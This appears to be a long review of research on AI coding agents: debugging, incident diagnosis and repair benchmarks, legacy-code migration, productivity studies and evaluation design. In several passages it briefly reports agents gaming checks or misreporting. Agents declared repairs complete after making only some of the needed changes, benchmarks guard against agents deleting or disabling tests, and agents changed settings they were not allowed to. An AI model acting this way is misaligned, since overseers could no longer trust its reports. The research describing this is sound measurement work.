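Some reasons for keeping code simple may matter less if agents, which read much faster than people, also do the later maintenance. Chapados and colleagues say they don't know whether human ideas of clean code should apply to agents. But messy code may still make more work for agents. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 465 agent-written pull requests and found that agents tended to process more text when reviewing and fixing code that scored worse on a measure designed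 to reflect how easily people can maintain it. The study doesn't establish that poor code caused the extra processing.

Pan and colleagues advise teams to run all earlier tests after every change an agent makes, rather than review its code for style. Their evidence supports running the tests better than it supports skipping the style review. The typical project in their study had fewer than 2,000 lines of code, and each sequence had only three tasks, so the study can't rule out structural problems that build up over years. A team that expects people to review or take over the code also has a reason to keep it readable, even if agents don't need it to be.

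## Diagnosing failures and updating legacy systems

Maintenance also includes finding out why running software has failed and moving old programs to newer technology. Engineers diagnosing a failure may have no description of the fault, and those updating an old program may have no tests to show whether it still works. Both kinds of work are therefore hard to turn into tasks like those in SWE-bench.

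### How developers search for a cause

*An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2021) analyzed 30 hours of recorded live streams in which 11 professional developers worked on open-source projects such as the Firefox browser and explained what they were doing. The recordings contained 89 debugging episodes. An episode began when a developer noticed an error or started to reproduce a reported bug, and ended when the developer fixed it or stopped trying.

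Developers spent an average of six minutes debugging bugs they had just introduced and 51 minutes on reported bugs. The longest quarter of the episodes, each over 12 minutes, accounted for 80% of all debugging time.

In episodes of less than a minute, developers mostly changed something and ran the program again. Editing and testing took 88% of the time in these episodes but only 54% in the long ones, where developers also spent 17% of the time reading code and 18% inspecting the program's internal state, for instance by printing values as it ran. They made their first edit after an average of three minutes in the long episodes, compared with six seconds in the short ones.

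Across all episodes, developers spent 54% of the time reading or editing code files. They spent most of the rest running the program and observing what it did. When they tested it, they usually checked the result by eye and used automated tests only 16% of the time.

Half of the episodes about reported bugs ended without a fix, because the developer either put the work off or needed more information to reproduce the bug. SWE-bench is built from merged fixes, so it includes only bugs that were fixed.

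The study included only ten reported bugs. The researchers also chose recordings with a lot of coding and little conversation, so the study probably understates how often developers ask a colleague for help.

### Failures in production

A failure in production, the live system that customers use, may come with only an alert. Suppose a company runs the Python component whose log file can grow without limit. Weeks after the clocks change, the disk fills and a database on the same machine stops saving orders. The engineer on call sees failed orders and may suspect yesterday's update to the order form. The engineer also can't reproduce the failure on their laptop, because it has plenty of free disk space.

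The engineer looks for the cause in telemetry, the records a system produces about itself while running. Metrics are regular measurements, such as free disk space. Logs are messages from individual programs, and traces follow one request through several programs. The engineer also checks what has changed recently and has to know what is normal for this system. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (Roy, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) says the work requires long experience with a team's particular services.

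Restoring service can be a separate job from repairing the code. An engineer might free up disk space within minutes and wait until the next day to repair a faulty log component.

### Diagnosing an incident from a snapshot

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests diagnosis on 59 incidents in systems that run on Kubernetes, software that manages programs spread over many machines. For each incident, the agent receives a folder of recorded alerts, events, metrics, logs and traces, and a map of how the programs depend on each other. It can search these files with ordinary commands for up to 100 turns, but it can't interact with the live system.

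In one task, users can't reach a website's front end, the part they interact with. A successful agent finds the cause in four steps:

1. The alerts show when the incident happened.
2. The traces and logs narrow the failure down to traffic involving the front end.
3. The map shows which services are affected.
4. The configuration files contain a network policy that blocks the front end.

The correct answer is the policy, `frontend-block-all-ports`. Agents submit a list of causes and score zero if they miss any real one. Otherwise, the score is the share of listed items that are real causes. An agent that names only the policy gets 100%, one that adds the front end gets 50%, and one that names only the front end gets zero.

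This rule discourages agents from listing everything that looks suspicious, but it can also penalize a defensible answer. The benchmark counts it as an error if an agent also names the tool used to introduce the fault. An engineer might well want to know about that tool, since it could cause the same fault again.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score in May 2026, at 47%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* leaderboard with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. The benchmark has only 59 incidents, so chance could easily explain the differences between these three.

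The scores include partial credit and deductions for extra answers, so they aren't directly comparable with resolve rates. But the ranking differs from those on patch tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash on ExpertCrowd-SWE, isn't among the top three here. It used fewer turns than any other model, 12.9 per incident, but a longer search might not have helped. In May, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%.

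An agent can also name the right cause without having established it. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 68% of the failures in an online shop but collected all the required evidence in only 39% of its investigations. Agents missed evidence mainly because they stopped too early. An engineer who acts on such a diagnosis can't tell whether the agent confirmed the cause or guessed it.

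Some wrong diagnoses may come from unfamiliarity with the system. Gopal and Krishnan (2026) studied this in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* using OpenRCA, an older benchmark of 335 failures. Agents get about 2 gigabytes of telemetry covering half an hour and have to identify the faulty component, the reason for the failure, and its starting time to within a minute. Gopal and Krishnan extracted the unusual measurements in advance and gave the same ones to every version of their agent, which used GPT-5.2.

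One version also received rules derived from earlier failures in a sister installation, such as which measurements distinguish one fault from another. These rules raised the share of fully correct answers from 14.1% to 35.9%. A fixed five-step procedure for investigating didn't improve the results. A new employee wouldn't know these rules either, so a low score on an unfamiliar system doesn't necessarily mean that an agent reasons badly. However, the rules came from failures whose causes were already known, and a company may not have good records of such failures.

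### Repairing a live system

*SREGym* (2026) points out that recorded telemetry can't show whether an agent would repair the system, or what it would learn by changing something and watching the effect. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested both by introducing faults into three working applications, including an online shop and a Slack-like chat service. The agent has an hour for each of the 20 tasks.

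After the agent finishes, simulated users keep sending requests for three minutes while the benchmark measures speed and errors. The benchmark also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts, and checks that the agent hasn't damaged any data or changed anything it wasn't allowed to. The best combination of model and effort setting passed 64.3% of its attempts. Averaged over all effort settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%.

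Agents made every change in the reference solution in 55% of attempts, but 41% of those attempts still failed. In about half of these failures, the only problem was that the system hadn't recovered. For example, a queue of delayed jobs might still be too long, or duplicate records created by the fault might remain. In nearly all the others, the agent failed a safety check, often because it kept changing settings after it had fixed them.

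Some of the queues might have cleared after the three minutes, so the benchmark may count a few slow recoveries as failures. Agents also declared the repair complete in 549 of the 595 attempts in which they had made only some of the necessary changes.

Fu and colleagues cite one comparison with people, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios in DBA-Bench, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%. The comparison covers a single type of database and may not reflect the newest agents.

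Tests that present incidents separately also omit some of the problems that on-call engineers face. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) keeps a system running continuously while faults overlap, some of them introduced by new software versions. An agent has to work out which symptoms come from the same fault and whether a recent change caused it.

### Moving Java programs to a newer version

Updating a legacy system is a different problem, because the program may work well before anyone changes it. *MigrationBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can move programs from Java 8, released in 2014, to Java 17, released in 2021. Newer versions of Java remove or restrict some features that old programs depend on, and many software libraries no longer support Java 8.

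There is no gold patch, since a program can be updated in many ways. A basic migration instead has to pass four checks:

- The program builds on Java 17 and passes all its existing tests.
- The compiled files are really in Java 17's format.
- The tests have the same names as before.
- At least as many tests run as before.

The last two checks make it harder for an agent to succeed by deleting or disabling tests. A full migration must also upgrade the libraries the program uses to their latest major versions. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on 300 programs, which the researchers chose to be harder than average.

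| What counts as success | Help with upgrading libraries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Program compiles for Java 17 | None | 97.7% |
| Basic migration | None | 71.7% |
| Full migration | None | 15.3% |
| Full migration | Instruction to upgrade them | 45.7% |
| Full migration | Instruction and a tool for looking up versions | 53.3% |

The 15.3% is a poor measure of ability because nobody had told the agent to upgrade the libraries. Adding one instruction tripled the rate. When the libraries were upgraded automatically beforehand, the same model completed 72.8% of full migrations on a sample from the whole collection, which has easier programs.

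The first two rows show that about a quarter of the programs compiled but didn't pass the checks that involve tests. Without those checks, they would have counted as successes. Liu and colleagues found 9,916 suitable Java 8 programs but had to set aside 4,814 because they had no tests. Half of the programs they kept have no more than two test cases, and only the compiler checks any code that the tests don't run.

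*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) uses only Java projects whose tests run at least half of the lines of code, 228 in all. A migration fails if that share falls by more than five percentage points. Of the 1,214 projects where the researchers could measure the share, only 284 reached half.

This extra check found a failure that the tests had missed. OpenAI's o3-mini updated a program that processes orders, and all the tests passed. But a component that tracks shipments no longer loaded. The program caught the error and wrote it to a log, so the tests didn't fail. The problem was visible only because the tests now ran fewer lines of code.

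Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 63.2% of its migrations passing the tests and 52.3% also passing the extra check. Models newer than these 2025 ones would probably score higher. The check also misses smaller shortcuts, since May and colleagues found that many improper changes reduced the share by less than five points.

### Preserving behavior that nobody wrote down

A migration should usually preserve a program's behavior, even when the behavior looks wrong. If a payroll program has rounded every deduction down for thirty years, the accounting system may expect those totals, and an agent that corrects the rounding could break the accounts. Bug-fixing benchmarks require the agent to change what a program does, so success on them doesn't show that it can leave such behavior unchanged.

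When a program has no tests, engineers can check a new version by running it and the old version on the same input and comparing the results. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes how the company did this for a European energy operator. The program, which simulates underground reservoirs, had 300,000 lines of Fortran 77 with no tests or central documentation. In the first stage, Mistral moved 40,000 lines to C++.

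Before the migration, Mistral made the Fortran program record its results at important intermediate points. If a variable for gas density was 42.71834 at one of these points, the C++ version had to produce the same number. This method preserves old mistakes too, so the operator's engineers can decide separately whether to correct them.

Agents left on their own wrote code that worked, but it kept the old structure and looked like Fortran in C++ syntax. A team of agents with different roles wrote better code but got stuck on bugs. In the end, a person supervised the agents, a reservoir engineer reviewed the design of each module, and people reviewed the pull requests.

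The comparison covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. It also requires an old program that still runs, which Mistral calls a favorable condition. The company sells this kind of work and doesn't say how many errors people found, so its account shows that the approach can work but not how reliably.

Old programming languages make mistakes harder to notice. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) tested agents on hundreds of tasks, 46% of them in COBOL. In one payroll task, an agent's program calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, but it ran normally, produced a plausible report and passed 24 of the 29 hidden tests. Java programs more often stop with an error message that points to the fault, which helps an agent correct itself.

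The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 34.8% of the COBOL tasks and 54.2% of the Java 7 tasks. The models date from early 2026, and Factory, the company behind the benchmark, sells its own coding agent. Still, as the payroll example illustrates, an agent can't rely on running the program to find its mistakes if a wrong result looks just like a right one.

### Where public evidence is thin

Many old systems consist of private code, and public benchmarks contain little of it. Legacy-Bench only approximates the special features of mainframes, the large computers that run much of the world's COBOL. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) describes existing benchmarks for legacy languages as narrow in their tasks and practical coverage. May and colleagues note that company systems might depend on outdated private libraries and approval procedures that public projects don't have.

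Some researchers do get access to private systems. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions about internal IBM COBOL code, and models answered 73% to 90% of them correctly. On public COBOL code, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 62.3% when the answer choices were removed, so the IBM figures probably overstate how well models could explain the code unaided. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) uses incidents from an unnamed company, but outsiders can't check whether the labels in private data like this are right or the incidents typical.

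The lack of public tests doesn't show that agents are bad at this work. They may do worse on private systems because they have seen little similar code and don't know the company's history. They may also do better than people expect, since they read code quickly and the engineers who wrote it may have retired. A fair comparison would be with the engineers available now, who may find the system just as unfamiliar.

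Human-led replacements are also slow and expensive. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent five years and $749.9 million on one, according to *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025). An agent could therefore be valuable even if it only helped engineers understand the old code.

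## Whether faster coding leads to more finished software

Developers with coding agents write far more code than they used to, but nobody else benefits until the software is finished and released. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured code output and releases for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, and found that releases increased much less than code.

### Comparing developers a year apart

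The study covers three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer supervises; and autonomous agents, which work alone and return a pull request. The researchers worked out when each developer adopted a tool from Microsoft's records of GitHub Copilot use and from traces in public repositories. For Claude Code, they used the date of the developer's first change to CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for the agent.

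An event study tracks an outcome in the weeks before and after an event, here the adoption of a tool. People often adopt a tool when they are starting a busy stretch of work, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had recently been about as active, and submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They used the previous year to avoid comparing adopters with people who were quietly using AI.

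Suppose an adopter goes from 4 commits (saved sets of related changes) a week to 9, and the matched developer went from 4 to 4.4 a year earlier. The adopter's rate rose by 125% and the matched developer's by 10%, so the estimated effect is the difference, 115%. The main results average such differences over weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting has passed. For autonomous agents, the researchers instead count the commits the agent wrote, as a share of the developer's earlier commits.

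To check whether busy periods explain the results, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had little lasting effect. Commits rose by a lasting 23% after developers adopted Docker, which packages programs to run the same way on different machines. Even if busy periods caused that whole rise, they would explain only a small part of the 109% rise for interactive agents.

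### From commits to releases

The table shows the estimated increase at each stage.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228.2% | 741.3% | 658.3% | 1,627.8% |
| Commits | 35.9% | 109.1% | 33.6% | 178.6% |
| Pull requests | 11.0% | 65.5% | 71.8% | 148.3% |
| Repositories worked on | 13.6% | 25.5% | 13.8% | 52.9% |
| Releases | 10.2% | 20.3% | – | 30.5% |

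In the paper's rounded figures, autocomplete raises commits by 40%, adding interactive agents brings the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brings it to 180%. With all three, the increase is only 50% for projects and 30% for releases. A "project" here is any repository the developer worked on, so the 50% doesn't measure completed projects. A release is a packaged version of the software with a version number and a list of changes.

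The 180% increase in commits includes autonomous agents, but the 30% figure for releases doesn't, because those agents can't publish a release themselves and the researchers made no release estimate for them. Without those agents, commits rise by 145%, which is a fairer comparison with the 30%. The totals also combine different groups of people, since the autocomplete users adopted it in 2022 and the agent users started in 2025.

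These are averages of each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, so the total number of commits probably rose by much less than 180%.

Developers who adopted Claude Code published an estimated 29% more releases, while the estimated effects of Copilot's interactive agent and Codex were close to zero. Claude Code may be more helpful, or it may have attracted developers who were better placed to benefit. All the adopters started by December 2025, so the study provides little evidence about the latest models. Claude Code's effect on commits rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025.

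### How the rest of the work limits the gain

Some loss between coding and releases is to be expected, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a share *f* of it becomes *s* times faster. That part now takes *f*/*s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *f*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the overall speed-up:

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *f*/*s* approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*). The surveys of engineers' time give very different values for *f*. If *f* is the 11% for coding new features, even instant coding would speed up the job by a factor of only 1.12. The limit is 1.64 if *f* is the 39% that Microsoft's developers spent on coding, bug fixing and testing, and 2.5 if it is the broadest figure, 60%.

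Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Dubach (2026), among others, applies it to AI coding tools. It can't be used in reverse to calculate how much work agents have taken over. Even if releases measured finished work perfectly, a 30% rise could mean that agents had made 23% of the job instant or 46% of it twice as fast.

The formula also assumes that the amount of other work stays the same. If an agent makes coding four times faster in a 40-hour week that includes 16 hours of coding, the same work takes 28 hours, a speed-up of 1.43. If reviewing the agent's code adds 6 hours, the speed-up falls to 1.18, and if it adds 12 hours, there is no speed-up.

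Engineers may also drop some of the other work. If the agent's explanations replace 6 hours of searching for information and asking colleagues, the week's work takes 22 hours. That is a speed-up of 1.82, higher than the limit of 1.67 that the formula gives for *f* = 0.4. But dropping work doesn't always save time overall, because a developer who stops reading code before submitting it may leave more for the reviewer to find.

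Demirer and colleagues use a more general version of the formula, in which each stage of production combines what the previous stage delivers with human effort. If the previous stage delivers *G* times as much and the human effort stays the same, the stage's own output rises by a factor of

(*θG*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *θ* is the weight of the previous stage's output, and *ρ* depends on how easily that output can substitute for human effort. When *ρ* = −1, this becomes the speed-up formula, with *θ* in place of *f* and *G* in place of *s*. The autocomplete results fit best with *θ* = 0.75 and *ρ* = −3, which means extra code is a very poor substitute for effort at the later stages.

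Applied five times, from lines through files, commits, pull requests and repositories to releases, the formula predicts that autocomplete's 228% rise in lines would increase releases by 9%, close to the measured 10%. With these values, even an unlimited amount of code would raise releases by less than 10%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is right, these agents must also help with later stages. The researchers call the model highly stylized, and a good fit doesn't prove that human effort limits releases.

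### Other reasons for the gap

The best direct evidence for a human bottleneck comes from the records of 718 firms. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used them to compare early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Resolving an issue requires putting the work into use, and the number of issues resolved didn't rise significantly. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

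Reviews also took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. The issues hadn't become larger, judging by a program's predictions of how long each would take an engineer. These figures come from the paper's August version. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a November update with data up to August 2026 and says it supports his view that developers can't read code as fast as they now produce it.

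Reviewers could be struggling because they receive more code or because they receive worse code. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, requested changes per pull request nearly doubled while pull requests stayed the same size. This suggests worse code, which would fit with maintainers rejecting many patches that pass their tests. However, stricter approval rules after outages could explain part of the increase.

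More reviewers would help with the volume of pull requests, while better drafts would reduce the work each review takes. AI reviewers may not be enough in either case. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Developers who used AI review liked it, but they had as much difficulty keeping up with pull requests as those who didn't. The survey didn't assign anyone to use AI review, so the teams with the longest queues may have been the keenest to adopt it, which could hide a benefit.

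Bottlenecks may not explain the whole gap on GitHub, because commits are a poor measure of useful work. A commit that fixes an agent's mistake counts as much as one that adds a feature. Demirer and colleagues point out that the number of lines per commit didn't fall, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller commits. But agents tend to write longer code, so a commit could accomplish less even if it contains more lines.

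Releases are an imperfect measure too. A project that publishes a new version every month can double the improvements in each one without publishing more often. Releases also lag behind the code, and in the study their number rose gradually after adoption, so the full effect may take longer than 30 weeks to appear. Chen and Stratton's results make it unlikely that release schedules explain everything, since resolved issues don't depend on how a project groups changes into releases.

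The release figures also cover fewer developers, because the researchers could calculate a percentage change only for those who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. For Claude Code, this left 2,800 developers, compared with 17,346 for commits. Developers who publish releases are probably more active than the rest, and active developers gained less from AI. This difference in activity is unlikely to account for most of the gap, though, because the researchers found a similar decline from stage to stage among developers at different levels of activity.

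Some of the extra code may never have been meant for release. People can now try an idea in an afternoon and abandon it, or build a small tool that only they will use. Such work could be worthwhile even though it doesn't increase the number of releases.

App store data show that releasing software doesn't guarantee users either. Developers released about 100,000 new iPhone apps in April 2026, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024. But the total ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to look for apps than before.

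### Why a randomized trial became hard to run

The GitHub and company studies are observational, so adopters might have differed from everyone else in ways the researchers couldn't see. METR avoided this problem by running a randomized trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. According to Dubach, the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

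That result describes early-2025 tools and is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

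Some developers refused to join the study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they didn't submit some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks to a trial, the trial would show no saving.

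METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people unwilling to work without AI. Other developers had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials in which everyone does the same set tasks, and trials that randomly assign whole developers, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI. The last design would prevent people from holding back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part.

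The 19% slowdown and the large rise in commits on GitHub can both be true. The trial measured time per task, while the GitHub study counted commits per week and mostly covered later tools. A developer who runs three agents at once could take longer over each task and still complete more tasks in a week.

### Time horizons measure length, not mix

Measuring an agent's time horizon doesn't require developers to give up AI. METR, which also used the measure in its experiment with maintainers, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, to establish how long each one takes. METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that human time. The horizon is the human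 time at which the predicted chance is 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

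The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

Equal increases in task length also don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

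A 27-hour time horizon is longer than three working days, but that doesn't mean an agent can do three days of an engineer's job. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and the people timed on them are new to the code. An engineer who knows the project might need much less than 27 hours for the same task. Three days of the job would also include many short pieces of work that METR's tasks leave out, such as a half-hour conversation to settle what a customer wants, which an agent with a 27-hour horizon could still fail at.

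Even among METR's tasks, a task's length only roughly predicts whether a model will succeed. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In actual use, too, agents' success depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a team's tasks were 80% monitoring and 20% serving code, its agents would succeed at 68% of them. With the proportions reversed, the same agents would succeed at 36% of tasks of the same length.

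Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on time horizons greatly overstate what agents do inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, he puts the horizon implied by METR's data at 33 times OpenAI's internal one. The exact ratio is doubtful because his comparison uses horizons estimated from another index of model ability rather than METR's direct measurements. But a large gap is plausible, because work inside a company is messier than a benchmark task and often has no answer that a program can check.

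METR has also begun testing such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks were meant to represent AI research rather than ordinary software engineering, but engineers also must make judgments that no test can settle, such as whether a feature is worth building.

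In the speed-up formula, a longer time horizon could increase *s*, because engineers can hand agents larger pieces of coding and spend less time on each. It could also increase *f* if agents become able to do coding tasks that used to be too long for them. But the time spent on meetings, review and settling requirements stays in 1 − *f* until agents can do that work too. A horizon measured on coding tasks can't show when that happens.

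## Building an evaluation from the work itself

An engineering team can test an agent on tasks from its own work instead of relying on a public benchmark. The team has to decide what the score will be used for, measure how often each kind of task comes up, sample tasks, choose how to check each kind, and report a score for each kind before averaging them.

### Choosing the tasks and the checks

The work an evaluation should include depends on how the results will be used. A team choosing between two agents needs to test them on the kinds of requests its engineers would hand over, and logs of earlier sessions may be enough to find these. A manager who wants to know how much of the engineers' job an agent could do needs a record of how they spend their working time.

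A random sample of tasks has about the same mix as the real work, but it contains very few rare tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a team checking an automatic grader on work in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 items would contain about two defective ones, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The team can instead sample equal numbers of each kind and weight the results by the real proportions when it calculates the average.

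Different kinds of work also need different checks.

| Kind of work | What the agent produces | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix or feature | Patch | Hidden tests and a maintainer's written criteria, as in FrontierCode |
| Question about code | Explanation | List of facts the answer must contain |
| Code review | Comments | Share of known faults found, and number of false alarms |
| Production failure | Repaired system | Simulated traffic and safety checks after the repair |
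| Vague request | Questions, then a patch | Whether the agent obtained the missing facts |
| Design | Plan | Ratings by engineers who don't know which agent wrote it |

If the team has no good way to check a kind of work, it can report that work as untested. Leaving the work out of the average without saying so implies that the agent does as well on it as on everything else.

### How the mix changes the score

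The overall score is the sum of *w* × *r* over all kinds of work, where *w* is a kind's share of the mix and *r* is the agent's success rate on it.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of implementation tasks (bug fixes and new features) and 50% of everything else. Implementation makes up 93.8% of SWE-bench Pro but 44.8% of the messages in JetBrains' editors. The agent would score 0.938 × 80% + 0.062 × 50%, or 78%, with SWE-bench Pro's mix of tasks and 0.448 × 80% + 0.552 × 50%, or 63%, with the JetBrains mix.

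The mix of tasks can also change which agent scores higher. A second agent that succeeds at 70% of implementation tasks and 65% of the rest would score 70% with the benchmark's mix, 8 points below the first agent, and 67% with the developers' mix, 4 points above it. With separate scores for each kind of task, a team could work out that the second agent is better whenever implementation makes up less than 60% of the team's requests.

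These success rates are invented. The mix of tasks affects an agent's score only if the agent does better on some kinds of task than others, and the effect grows with those differences.

### Weighting by number, time or value

The share *w* can be a share of tasks, of working hours or of economic value. Suppose a team has 100 tasks in a month:

| Kind of work | Tasks | Human hours per task | Value per task | Agent's success rate |
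|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 60 | 0.25 | $100 | 90% |
| Bug fixes | 30 | 2 | $2,400 | 60% |
| New features | 10 | 12.5 | $4,200 | 30% |

The agent succeeds at 75% of the tasks. But new features take 125 of the 200 hours, so weighting by time lowers the score to 44%. Weighting by value gives 51%, because bug fixes account for 60% of the value.

An engineer can use the share of tasks to see how often a request will work. The share of hours is a better starting point for estimating how much labor the agent could replace, though it isn't the same as the time saved, since someone still has to write the requests and check the results. The share of value would be the most useful to the company, but it is the hardest to measure. For example, an hour spent closing a security hole might prevent a loss of millions, or it might prevent no loss because nobody would ever have found the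 hole.

Weighting tasks by the average time for their kind can overstate the score if the agent succeeds mainly at the shorter tasks of each kind. If the three features it completed took only 5 hours each, it did 15 of the 125 hours of feature work, or 12% instead of 30%. The time-weighted score then falls from 44% to 32%. Weighting each task by its own length is therefore safer.

### Agent benchmarks and the US job market

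In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared agent benchmarks with work across the whole US economy. They collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and had GPT-5 match a sample of 10,288 tasks to the occupations and skills in O\*NET, a US government database of what workers do. Two people also checked 90 tasks, and agreement was about 90%.

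The tasks were heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks involved management and 0.3% involved legal work. Management looks even more neglected when occupations are weighted by total pay (the number of workers times the median salary), because managers' share of pay is larger than their share of jobs. Wang and colleagues suspect that benchmark builders choose programming because its tasks are easy to specify and check.

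A benchmark for coding agents doesn't need to include legal work, so the 7.6% isn't a flaw in SWE-bench. The figure matters when someone treats progress on coding benchmarks as progress on work in general.

The results for skills are more relevant to software engineers. The benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers. These skills account for 3.1% and 2.4% of US employment when workers are weighted by how important each skill is to their job. (The paper gives the combined share as less than 5%, but its figures add up to 5.5%.) Interacting with other people is almost absent from the benchmarks, although the Microsoft developers described earlier spent a quarter of their time on meetings and email.

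Coverage varies a lot between benchmarks. Wang and colleagues' percentages imply that SWE-bench involves 7 of the 41 skills in their list, SWE-bench Pro involves 12, and GDPval, a test of professional tasks from many occupations, involves 24. But a benchmark counts as covering a skill if even one task involves it, so high coverage doesn't guarantee a thorough test.

### Comparing a benchmark with a team's past changes

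Implementation tasks can differ greatly even if they have the same label. A bug fix might correct one line in a forgotten file or alter a component that half the program depends on. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, describe these differences with a Spread-Novelty-Centrality profile, which they calculate from a task's gold patch and the surrounding code. It has seven indicators:

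- **Spread** has two. Entropy measures how evenly the changed lines are divided among *n* files. If *p* is each file's share of the lines, entropy is the sum of −*p* × log₂(*p*) over the files, divided by log₂(*n*). A 90/10 split between two files scores 0.47, a 50/50 split scores 1, and a patch to a single file scores 0. Radius is the share of the project's folders that lie on the paths to the changed files.
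- **Novelty** is the number of added lines divided by the number of added and removed lines. A patch that adds 30 lines and removes 10 scores 0.75.
- **Centrality** has four. Fan-in and fan-out are the shares of the project's import links that lead to and from the changed modules. Churn is the share of commits in the previous 180 days that touched the changed files. Mass is the changed functions' share of the project's code, counting both length and complexity.

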